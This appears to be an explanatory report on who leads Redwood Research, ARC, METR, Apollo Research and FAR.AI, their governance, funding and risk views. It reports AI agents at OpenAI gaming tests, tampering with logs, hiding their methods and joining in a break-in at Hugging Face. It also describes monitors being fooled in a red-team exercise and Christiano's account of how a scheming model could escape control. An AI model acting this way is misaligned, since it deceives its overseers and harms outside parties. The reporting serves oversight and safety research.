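# Who runs Redwood Research, ARC, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI

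## The five organisations and their leaders in December 2026

Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI research the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. They are separate from government and from the frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), but work with both. All five started between 2021 and 2023, and a founder or early executive still leads each one.

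| Organisation | Founded | Founders | Legal form | Chief executive or executive director | Other senior posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 2021 | Nate Thomas, with Buck Shlegeris and Bill Zito as fellow executives from the first year | Nonprofit | Buck Shlegeris, CEO | Nate Thomas, board chair (2024 filing) |
| ARC | 2021 | Paul Christiano | Nonprofit | Paul Christiano, executive director and president | Jacob Hilton, vice-president of research |
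| METR | 2022, as a project of ARC | Beth Barnes | Nonprofit | Beth Barnes, CEO | Chris Painter, president; Stephanie Palla, director of operations |
| FAR.AI | 2022 | Adam Gleave and Karl Berzins | Nonprofit | Adam Gleave, CEO | Karl Berzins, president; Boston Nyer, chief operating officer; Edward Yee, chief growth officer |
| Apollo Research | 2023 | Marius Hobbhahn and others | Public benefit corporation since January 2026 | Marius Hobbhahn, CEO | Chris Akin, chief operating officer; Charlotte Stix, chief governance officer; Alexander Meinke, head of research |

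In the second half of 2026, ARC's staff pages listed Christiano as its head, Apollo Research's *About Apollo* listed Hobbhahn, and *Meet the people behind FAR.AI* listed Gleave. METR's *Beth Barnes* still listed Barnes as founder and CEO in June. The record for Redwood is older. Redwood's tax filing for 2024, in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, lists Shlegeris (as Michael Shlegeris) as chief executive and director, and Thomas as unpaid chair of the board.

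Ryan Greenblatt has probably moved from Redwood to METR, so the table lists no chief scientist for Redwood. He had that title in the 2024 filing and in Forethought's *Ryan Greenblatt* in May 2026. Forethought is a research organisation, and he sits on its board. By late November, METR listed him among its technical staff.

### What they set out to do and what they do now

The founders all worked on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Redwood Research began as a laboratory for applied alignment research and had ten people on staff in October 2021. It is now best known for its work on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems safe to use even if they are misaligned. Redwood's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* describes the experiment that introduced the idea, in which researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 as a stand-in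 for a deceptive model and tested ways of catching backdoors (hidden security holes) in code. Redwood also advises Google DeepMind and Anthropic on assessing and reducing the risk from misaligned agents.

Christiano founded ARC after leading alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. ARC is the most theoretical of the five organisations and has five full-time researchers, including Christiano. They are developing what he calls "white-box analysis of neural networks", which means explaining a model's behaviour from its internal calculations. At present, the way to find out how often a model will solve a certain kind of mathematics problem is to run it and count how often it succeeds. ARC would like to deduce the answer from the model's internal calculations, and to deduce in the same way when a model that behaves well in training will stop doing so.

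METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) grew out of ARC's work on evaluations, which test what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. METR started by measuring what AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, can do on a computer, from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research. More recently it has also studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions. METR is concerned about loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems. This is usually called AI takeover when the systems seize power. METR also checks what developers write about their own models. In October 2025 it published an outside review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

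Apollo Research started in mid-2023, according to its *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024). The founders chose to begin with deception, where a model seems aligned but hides from its overseers that it is not. In its founding announcement, Apollo argued that many catastrophic scenarios depend on deception, and that good detection would help almost everyone else in the field by giving alignment researchers better feedback on their methods and lawmakers concrete failures to examine. Apollo now uses the word "scheming" for an AI system covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. In 2024 it tested OpenAI's o1 model before release and published the first evidence that frontier models can scheme. It also advises governments and offers companies a product, Watcher, that monitors coding agents for dangerous behaviour.

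FAR.AI has the widest range of activities of the five. Gleave finished a doctorate in artificial intelligence at Berkeley in 2022, the year he and Berzins founded the organisation. METR's *Adam Gleave* says his aim is for automated systems to "verifiably act according to human preferences", including in situations that the designer did not foresee. FAR.AI's staff do their own research, build prototypes of promising methods at close to the scale of frontier models, and then try to get developers and governments to adopt them. They also test models before release, make grants to other researchers and run conferences. Conferences are a good deal of the work; the July 2026 staff list had eight people under events and programmes.

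### What a chief executive, a president and a board decide

In a small nonprofit, the chief executive, also called the executive director, hires the staff, sets the research programme and spends the budget. The board is legally responsible for the organisation. It appoints the chief executive, approves their pay and can dismiss them, but it does not usually direct the research.

Redwood had only three voting directors, according to its 2024 filing, which the website Siviq reproduces. Two of them counted as independent under the tax authority's rules, and Thomas spent an average of only two hours a week chairing the board. The directors received the tax return before Redwood filed it. If a director or officer had a financial interest in a contract, a majority of those without one had to approve it. Redwood has no members or shareholders to elect the directors, and nobody outside the board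 has to ratify its decisions.

Shlegeris, Christiano and Gleave each sit on the board that oversees them, which is ordinary practice, and none of the three has a majority. Christiano's fellow directors at ARC are Shlegeris and Ben Hoskin. Gleave's at FAR.AI in July 2026 were Lawrence Chan and Sawyer Bernath. At either organisation, the other two directors could remove the chief executive if they agreed.

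The title of president means different things at different organisations. At METR, Painter holds it as a separate job. METR's *Chris Painter* describes him as leading its dealings with governments and AI companies and expanding its risk assessments, while Barnes oversees the technical team that designs and runs the evaluations. At ARC, president is a legal office that Christiano holds in addition to being executive director. At FAR.AI, the president is Berzins, the co-founder who is not chief executive.

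Apollo is a public benefit corporation, while the other four are nonprofits. A nonprofit has no owners and may not distribute a surplus. A public benefit corporation may make profits for its shareholders, who normally elect the board, but its directors must weigh the shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. (OpenAI's operating company, OpenAI Group, has the same form.) Apollo Research (2026) announced a further safeguard, reserving one of the three board seats for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He can object and can resign in public, but he cannot win a board vote alone.

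### Ties among the five

Two of the chief executives currently sit on the board of another of the five organisations. Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, is on ARC's board and so has a vote on who runs ARC. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, is on METR's board, according to his biography, and so has a similar say over Barnes. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* shows that he was already a director in 2024 and that METR did not pay him for it. The head of ARC is not currently on Redwood's board, and Barnes is not on FAR.AI's.

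Below board level, the closest current tie is between METR and Redwood. Greenblatt appears to have moved between them. Ajeya Cotra, a Redwood director until August 2024, now works on METR's technical staff. In August 2026 two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist published a joint investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. An employee of each organisation later spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents internally. ARC and METR have a smaller link through Kyle Scott, ARC's treasurer, who was listed as METR's secretary and treasurer in its 2024 filing.

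Other ties have ended. METR began as ARC Evals, a project inside ARC, and METR's *Emma Abele* credits Abele, who remains on METR's board, with helping to turn it into a separate nonprofit. Christiano stayed on for a time as adviser and board member, but METR's *Paul Christiano* now states that he has no affiliation with it. He was also on Redwood's first board with Thomas and Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Christiano left that board in June 2023 and Karnofsky left that November.

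Apollo is less closely connected to the other four organisations. Until it became a company, it was legally a project of Rethink Priorities, a research charity that received donations on its behalf. The only outside director Apollo has announced does not lead any of the other four.

Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley, connects several of the others. Redwood created it for organisations concerned with the long-term future, and reported that people from ARC and Open Philanthropy often worked there in its early days. Redwood has since given the programme to a separate nonprofit. Redwood's 2024 filing includes a $250,000 grant and $429,955 of building improvements that went to the new body in the handover. Constellation now fills seven floors and houses more than 25 organisations, along with visiting researchers, funders, and people from government and the frontier developers.

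Thomas led Constellation after stepping down as Redwood's chief executive. Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas* still lists leading Constellation as his job, but it is out of date. In December 2026, Nicole Ross was interim chief executive of Constellation Institute, the nonprofit that runs Constellation, and The Org's staff directory entry, *Nate Thomas*, describes him as a former CEO who remains an adviser.

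### What "independent" can mean

People in the field often call these organisations independent, which can mean at least three things: that an organisation does not depend on AI companies for funding, that AI companies do not control it, or that it reaches its conclusions separately from the other four. An organisation can be independent in one of these senses but not in another.

METR has the most explicit funding rule. It has accepted no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts free use of the companies' models in quantities it calls significant. Such access can be expensive. Redwood paid OpenAI $150,018 for access to its models in 2024, about a twentieth of Redwood's spending that year. METR has previously worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments.

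Apollo's position is different because it intends to make money in this market. It expects frontier developers' demand for its research and evaluations to grow, and it is offering its monitoring product first to companies at the forefront of building or using AI agents. Some of the companies whose models it evaluates may therefore also be its customers. Philanthropy still helps fund part of its research and its governance work, which reduces the commercial pressure but does not remove it.

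No frontier developer is among the investors Apollo Research named in January 2026, and the other four organisations have no owners. But outside evaluators need a developer's permission to see anything that isn't already public, and the most useful things to see are inside the company. After the Hugging Face incident, Apollo argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught a problem that arose much earlier in development, and that outside evaluators need the same access as employees. In November 2026 it described a trial of this with OpenAI, in which six evaluators worked for four months across training, testing and internal use. Evaluators with this access learn far more than outsiders do, but they depend on the company's continued goodwill. The terms for publishing their findings and for the company to end the arrangement are therefore very important. Apollo addresses this by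 reporting publicly, including on the limits of what its evaluators could see.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group, appointed Christiano to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. He also attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The Foundation seat gives him more influence over a frontier developer than any of the other four chief executives has. He is also a senior technical adviser at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that succeeded the US AI Safety Institute, where he recuses himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The Foundation called him "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. He may well remain independent, but as a director he now shares responsibility for OpenAI's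 safeguards, so he no longer judges them publicly as an outsider.

Independence from one another is the weakest of the three. The organisations have shared directors and staff, and some of their money has come from the same funders. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given Redwood more than $9.4 million, according to the EA Forum, and Karnofsky was on Redwood's board at the time. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records a grant of $2,178,700 to Apollo, which followed earlier support in June 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported both Redwood and METR.

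These connections make agreement among the leaders weaker evidence that they are right. If Shlegeris and Christiano put similar odds on a catastrophe, they may not have reached those estimates independently, since they have overseen each other's organisations and have had years to discuss the question. The connections don't make the leaders' opinions wrong, and funders who worry about AI takeover will naturally support people who share that worry.

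## Redwood Research and ARC: Thomas, Shlegeris, Christiano and Hilton

### Redwood's change of chief executive

Nate Thomas was Redwood's first chief executive, with Buck Shlegeris as chief technology officer and Bill Zito as chief operating officer. Thomas held the post for two years and then went to run the Constellation office, according to his Redwood Research biography. Redwood began its research in mid-2021, so Shlegeris probably succeeded him around mid-2023.

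Some accounts give 2024 instead, but the tax filings on ProPublica support the earlier date. The filing for 2022 lists Shlegeris as chief technology officer, and the filing for 2023 lists him as chief executive and Thomas as board chair. Redwood paid Thomas $274,361 in 2022 and $183,333 in 2023, when a related organisation, probably the new Constellation entity, paid him another $91,091.

Shlegeris came to Redwood from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment nonprofit. The organisation he took over was shrinking. At least four technical staff left during 2023, and spending fell from $12.6 million that year to $2.9 million in 2024. Part of the fall came from handing over Constellation, but the research staff was also very small by then. Siviq's copy of the 2024 filing lists six employees in total. Redwood received less than $10,000 in donations in 2024 and relied on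 its reserves, which stood at $6.5 million at the end of the year.

In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, recorded in mid-2025 and released in January 2026, Shlegeris and Greenblatt speak frankly about what went wrong in Redwood's early years. Redwood's first project tried to stop a language model from ever adding an injury when it continued a piece of fan fiction. The first write-up made the results sound better than they were, and Redwood had to publish an apology and a more cautious account. Shlegeris says he felt pressure to project strength because Redwood was competing with Anthropic for staff, and that he regrets it.

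In late 2021 Redwood also began working on interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. A year later its researchers had a way to score the quality of such explanations, and the ones they tested from other people scored poorly. Shlegeris now thinks Redwood should not have worked on interpretability at all. He would rather have spent the time thinking about how AI development was likely to go and what a safety plan would need. Redwood's later work on AI control starts from that kind of question.

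### Greenblatt's move to METR

Ryan Greenblatt, formerly Redwood's chief scientist, now works at METR. He came to Redwood around December 2021 to write teaching material for a three-week machine-learning course for people interested in AI safety. Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, took the course. In August 2026 MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, still listed Greenblatt at Redwood, but METR's own staff list from November includes him. That list puts outside research collaborators under a separate heading, so he is unlikely to be a visitor. He probably moved between August and November.

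### What Thomas and Shlegeris say about the risk

Thomas has published research on AI safety and has run two organisations concerned with it, but he appears to have said nothing in public about how likely an AI catastrophe is, how or when it might happen, or what should be done.

Shlegeris has said much more, though he gave no probability of his own when the subject came up on the podcast. He asked Greenblatt for his "P(doom)", the field's slang for the probability of catastrophe. Greenblatt put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 35%. He gave about a 50% chance of any catastrophic outcome, including AI takeover and the seizure of power by people who would do very bad things with it.

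When he was younger, Shlegeris assumed that the future would be very good as long as AI didn't kill everyone. He no longer expects that. He said his largest source of uncertainty was that humans might stay in control and still make terrible choices about what to do with the future. He ranked this above AI takeover, the concentration of power in the wrong hands, and failures of "acausal" coordination, meaning coordination between agents who cannot communicate but can reason about what the other will do. He said he was not very confident of the order.

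Redwood nevertheless spends most of its effort on preventing takeover, because Shlegeris and Greenblatt think they can do more about it than about the other problems. Shlegeris tells recruits that the work is good for reducing takeover risk. This is true, but he worries that saying so may mislead them, because his own reasons are broader and, in his word, "weird".

He spoke of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development, as something today's countries would live through. He did not give a date in that discussion.

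He expects that a company building dangerous systems may be moving fast and behaving recklessly, with little to spare for safety. Redwood therefore looks for measures that are fairly easy to carry out but might not get done. He thinks safety staff find it easier to plan for this at companies that care less about safety. At Anthropic, he says, staff have more trouble admitting that their company may have to rely on makeshift precautions. Greenblatt worries that Redwood may now be too cautious in its choice of research, and that the field as a whole may be making too few new and ambitious bets; ARC is making one.

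### ARC under Christiano and Hilton

Paul Christiano earned a doctorate in statistical learning theory at Berkeley before joining OpenAI. There he did some of the foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give answers they would rate highly. He founded ARC in 2021 and joined the US government in 2024, where he was technical lead at the US AI Safety Institute and then at its successor, CAISI.

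Jacob Hilton ran ARC while Christiano was away, and MATS's *Jacob Hilton* still listed him as executive director in December 2025. He trained as a pure mathematician, with a doctorate in set theory from Leeds, and previously worked at OpenAI on human feedback, interpretability and scaling laws (the regular way models improve as they grow). In August 2026 Christiano returned as executive director and Hilton became vice-president of research. Hilton appears to have published no estimate of the probability or date of a catastrophe. His choice of work suggests he thinks better theory would help, but it doesn't show how much he thinks it would help.

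Christiano still led ARC in mid-November 2026. He had promised to focus mainly on it for only six months, until about February 2027, and said he might then spend more time advising governments and AI developers. ARC was looking for a chief of staff and someone to lead the automation of its research.

### Why training might produce a takeover

When Christiano announced his return, he explained why he preferred a long-shot theoretical project to more urgent work. His argument begins with how developers correct bad behaviour. They create situations in which a model can misbehave, and penalise it when it does, until it misbehaves less. They hope the model will learn to do what they intend, but it may instead learn to keep seeking reward, the score that training gives for success, while trying harder to avoid penalties. Christiano thinks the evidence of the last few years has made this failure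 look more likely.

A powerful model of this kind might eventually escape human control so that it could cheat without penalty. Its developer would try to detect the escape, regain control and retrain the model, so the model would also have a reason to prevent detection. Christiano thinks a very capable model in use almost everywhere could probably stop humans from ever regaining control.

A scheming model could be worse. According to Christiano, today's models focus on the immediate task and would take over only if that helped them complete it. A model with an ambitious long-term goal might look better aligned than today's models. Models already detect when someone is testing them, so a model whose goal was to be used as widely as possible would behave well in every test. If training happened to push a model towards such a goal, its good behaviour would earn reward, and further training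 might make it more capable without correcting the goal.

The difficulty in both cases is that developers can only reward or punish what a model does in training. A model that behaves well to avoid punishment or to win wider use acts the same in training as an aligned one, but will behave differently later, when it has a real opportunity to take over. Christiano says that developers have only crude tools for controlling how a model will behave at that point.

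### What the 20–30% means

Most current alignment research tries to shape how models generalise from their training, to prevent malicious behaviour or to detect misalignment. Christiano thinks this is good work, but guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He means that developers could no longer use these methods to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over.

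His estimate of the overall chance of an AI takeover is similar, but he calls that partly a coincidence. A takeover could happen even if existing methods are good enough in principle, because companies could apply them badly. It could also be avoided if those methods break down, as long as someone finds a replacement in time.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two probabilities can differ. Suppose existing methods have a 25% chance of breaking down and half of those cases end in takeover, which contributes 12.5 percentage points to the risk of takeover. Suppose also that in the other 75% of cases, where the methods could work, one in ten still ends in takeover because of poor execution. That adds 7.5 points, for a total of 20%. Better execution would reduce only the 7.5 points, while a new method of the kind ARC wants would mainly reduce the 12.5.

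One commenter on the announcement thought the figure made no sense, because if today's models are not aligned, as Christiano himself says, then existing methods have already failed. The objection doesn't hold under Christiano's definition, since a method can leave a model imperfectly aligned and still prevent it from taking over.

The commenter's other objection, which was harder to answer, was that he could think of no method in use that had a chance of working on much more capable systems. He thought most of what companies call alignment was adding training exercises loosely associated with good behaviour. He argued that recent hacking incidents had occurred at about the same rate in all companies' models, although the companies invest very different amounts in alignment. He added that supervision was so poor that models had hacked several outside companies and nobody noticed for weeks.

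Christiano replied that he does count such adjustments to training among existing methods, along with training on documents about the intended behaviour and having another model monitor a system in use. He is more optimistic than the commenter that they will help, but he didn't think the difference was worth arguing about there. So his 70–80% confidence that existing methods will last rests largely on his own judgement. The incidents do not refute it, since he already expects companies to apply the methods badly. But if the commenter is right, the chance of a breakdown is well above 30%, and the case for looking for a new method is stronger than Christiano claims.

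### ARC's two bets

Christiano argues against waiting for the breakdown before looking for a new method, even though far more capable AI could help by then. He expects that existing methods would have provided months or years of extra time, but not decades. He thinks a four-year delay is less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of danger. People would be busy with immediate threats, and AI systems might still produce research that looks good but is unsound. He also doubts that the breakdown would teach researchers much that they could not work out now. He thinks the only necessary difference between a model that tries to hack Hugging Face to earn reward and one that tries to take over the US government is capability.

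ARC plans to predict a model's behaviour from its internal calculations and to use those predictions to train the model better. It would do this by building them into the "loss function", the measure of error that training reduces.

The plan depends on two bets. One is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation. In Christiano's example, a physicist simulating billiard balls on a table might expect them to spread out evenly but find that they collect on one side. Christiano says that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the process well enough that their calculations roughly match the result. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls a form of this belief the "no coincidence principle". Neural networks are the main exception so far, but Christiano thinks they differ from other programs only because they are much more complicated. He considers this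 bet very likely to succeed.

The other bet is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians find patterns by hand and have reliably explained them by hand. Training finds far more complicated patterns by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's internal numbers a little at a time to reduce its errors. ARC hopes to find the explanations by a similar automatic search. Christiano puts this bet's chance of success below 50%.

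Redwood's experience is a reason for doubt. Greenblatt once tried to work out how small language models choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. He found a mass of overlapping rules of thumb, and no obvious way to reproduce the models' predictions except by training another model. ARC has a partial answer, because it needs an explanation that a computer can find and use to make accurate predictions, even if a person couldn't read it. But Shlegeris, who sits on ARC's board, recalls that around 2022 he and his colleagues hoped ARC's theorists might come close to solving alignment within a few months, which did not happen.

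Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks its work over the next few years might cut the risk of takeover from 20% to 19.6%, which would mean a 1 in 250 chance that the work prevents a takeover. This estimate allows for the chance that ARC falls short of those goals, for smaller ways the work might help, and for what would happen without ARC.

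That would be an extraordinary return for a group of five researchers. But the effect is far too small for anyone to check afterwards, and the estimate depends on several guesses multiplied together. The research itself is easier to judge. Christiano says that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within six to twelve months.

### Christiano's other posts and his November forecasts

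Christiano continued his government work after returning to ARC, and advises CAISI one day a week. Since September 2026 he has also sat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its safety committee, which Zico Kolter chairs.

His recusal from model evaluations at CAISI covers OpenAI's competitors too, which is sensible because a director of one company should not help the government test another's products. It also limits what he can do for CAISI, where evaluating frontier models was a large part of his earlier work. The recusal applies only to his government post, so he can still run ARC and speak for himself.

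He did so in November. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (2026), *We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government*, Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he put the chance of an actual takeover in the next year at about 10%. EconoTimes, a less established outlet, reported in *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) that he put the chance at nearly 50% over three years if AI companies fail to take proactive steps.

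These numbers are more alarming than the ones he gave in August, but they are estimates of different things. The one-in-three figure is about what AI could do, while the 10% is about what it will do. The 50% applies only if the companies fail to act, while his August estimate of roughly 20–30% covered every case. He could hold both views if he thinks the companies are about as likely to act as not. He may also have become more worried since August.

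He told Patel that no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting humans control a superintelligence. This is compatible with his August view that existing methods will probably not break down, because that view covered all the methods together, and only until AI becomes broadly superhuman. He thinks that fixing the ways models cheat for reward and grading their work better should help for the next few generations of models. After that, the hope is that AI systems will solve the problem themselves during the intelligence explosion.

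His main recommendation was that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers anyone would need to copy a model. Otherwise, he argued, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still being developed, and American companies would then feel unable to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. "I think they should stop that right now," he said of the algorithm work, according to Constantin. He was speaking as a private citizen, but two months earlier he had joined the board that controls OpenAI, one of the companies he was asking to stop.

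## METR: Barnes, Abele and Painter

### From a project inside ARC to a separate nonprofit

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and started the evaluations project at ARC that became ARC Evals. At OpenAI she had helped set safety targets and checked code-writing models for misalignment before their release, according to METR. She had also worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on scaling laws.

ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and in December it became a separate nonprofit called METR, according to *Updates*, METR's list of its announcements. Also in September 2023, it described "responsible scaling policies", in which a developer commits to adding safeguards as its models become more capable. Many developers have since adopted policies based on this idea.

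Emma Abele, whose background is in fluid mechanics, joined in March 2023 as chief of staff and gradually took over more of the management. In April 2024 she moved from president to executive director, and Barnes became head of research. Abele went on leave in February 2025 but still advises METR. Her two METR biographies describe her work as a manager and don't include her views on AI risk.

METR announced Abele's promotion, but its list of updates includes no announcement of Barnes's return as chief executive or Chris Painter's appointment as president. Barnes probably became chief executive again after Abele's leave began, and she held the post by June 2026. Painter has the title that Abele gave up in April 2024. He had it by 7 August 2026, when the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank where he is an adjunct senior fellow, called him METR's president in *The White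 House's Secret AI Rules* (2026).

Painter once held a fellowship at the US Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and at METR he has helped shape the safety policies that developers publish. Barnes oversees the technical team. In keeping with this division of work, Painter testified to the Senate in autumn 2026, while Barnes co-wrote two assessments.

### METR's position and Barnes's

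METR's official position is that humanity could lose control of AI systems that are broadly more capable than people and pursue conflicting goals. METR thinks this could happen even though most people don't want it, because decision-makers might not see the danger coming, or some might see it but fail to agree on how to avert it.

METR gives no probability or date in this statement. It says the timing is hard to predict, and that events could move too fast for people to respond once the danger is obvious. It therefore wants early warnings backed by evidence, and ways for outsiders to verify what developers are doing to reduce the risk. An older version listed finding new cybersecurity exploits among the things AI would probably do one day, but METR removed that example because AI systems can now do it.

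Barnes is METR's founder and chief executive, so she presumably agrees with most of its mission statement, but the statement is not her personal forecast. Her name is also on two more specific judgements from late 2026: the October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which has eleven authors. These show what Barnes will endorse in public alongside her staff, but her personal odds of a catastrophe can't be inferred from them.

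### The Hugging Face incident and Painter's testimony

Painter testified on 30 September 2026 at a Senate subcommittee hearing on "rogue AI", which dealt mainly with the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that July. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), he said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 eventually took part in the break-in.

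The agents had worked out how to cheat on the tests, then spent days trying to hide it. They tried to interfere with logs and to disguise how they had completed their tasks. Painter called the hack "just an offshoot" of this more ambitious effort.

For anyone worried about loss of control, the concealment is more serious than the break-in. A company with reliable records of what its agents do can detect a hack and respond, but it may not know anything has happened if agents can alter those records. A week after the hearing, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security.

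The incident also supports METR's January 2025 argument that testing a model just before release is not enough because models can be dangerous earlier. These agents were running inside OpenAI, in a test meant to measure what they could do.

Much of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood and working under contract to METR. According to the report's opening, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July. METR published the 91-page report in late August. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI had no legal duty to make so much detail public.

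In written testimony (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026), Painter discussed patterns across the industry and how to anticipate future incidents. He told the senators that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what researchers had observed.

METR's other work suggests that weak monitoring is not unique to OpenAI. Earlier in 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to beat, presumably because a model does much of its planning in text that a monitor can read.

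At the hearing, Painter called for more public disclosure of what frontier models can do and of incidents involving them, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm, and disclosure would complement it because courts can act only on harm that somebody knows about. Senator Andy Kim worried that many incidents may never become public.

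In September OpenAI proposed a framework for reporting incidents publicly, after identifying six new ones of its own. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, welcomed the companies' efforts but said they depended on goodwill and were not enough.

### What METR concluded about Anthropic

METR's most detailed judgements of a single company in 2026 are about the automation of AI research at Anthropic. AI systems that speed up AI research could set off recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion. People would then have less time to notice and correct problems.

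In February Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR could have made this criticism even if it thought the risk was low.

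By November METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But it disagreed about how close the danger was, because it thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). A company sets such a threshold below the level at which it expects serious danger, so that it has time to prepare. Models can therefore cross it while the risk is still low, but a company that doesn't notice loses some of that time.

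On the same day, METR published a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read AI commentator, summarises the results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

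Mowshowitz adds his own forecast that, by naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement is less than a year away. METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both significantly uncertain about it.

The study makes METR's verdict of low risk less reassuring. METR published the verdict on 5 November, but it covers models from 15 July, sixteen weeks earlier. If progress has doubled in speed, those sixteen weeks were equivalent to about seven months at the old pace. Even if the review of July's models was accurate, readers may learn little from it about the models a company was using by the time it was published.

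### The November capability update

Barnes's November update measured publicly available models on skills relevant to AI research. It extended METR's best-known measure, the "time horizon". METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, and rates each task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. A model with an eight-hour horizon can complete tasks that would take a person about eight hours. The model may finish much faster or slower, and a long horizon on one set of tasks doesn't mean it can do a full day's work in every job.

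METR's plot had shown the time horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. In the update, METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. It also added more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, for which it had to estimate how long a human would take.

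Models did poorly on the open-ended tasks. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which works well when a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to a choice such as which research direction to pursue, where success is difficult to define and may take months to appear.

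METR's staff design evaluations, so they know what a useful one looks like. They were also grading possible replacements for part of their own work, which could have made them stricter, but strictness alone would hardly explain a score of zero. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long questioned claims about AI's abilities, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the result. He said the field needed much more work of this kind.

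Models' weak judgement should slow the automation of research at some point, yet METR observed no such bottleneck at Anthropic. Both findings could be right, because models can speed up the work by writing and running code while people still choose the experiments. The models' poor judgement would matter much more if a company tried to remove its researchers from the process. A developer may also have better models internally than the public ones METR tested.

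### Money, access and the right to redact

METR accepts free use of AI companies' models but no funding from them. It also bans donations from employees of frontier developers, including gifts made "at the direction of" an employee. In 2024 it received its first large-scale funding through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. In August 2026 METR said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, more than twenty times what Redwood spent in 2024. With that much money from other sources, METR could keep operating if an AI company stopped cooperating with it.

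But METR could not do the same work without that cooperation. METR (2026) summarised its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The evaluation relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. Anthropic could then review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

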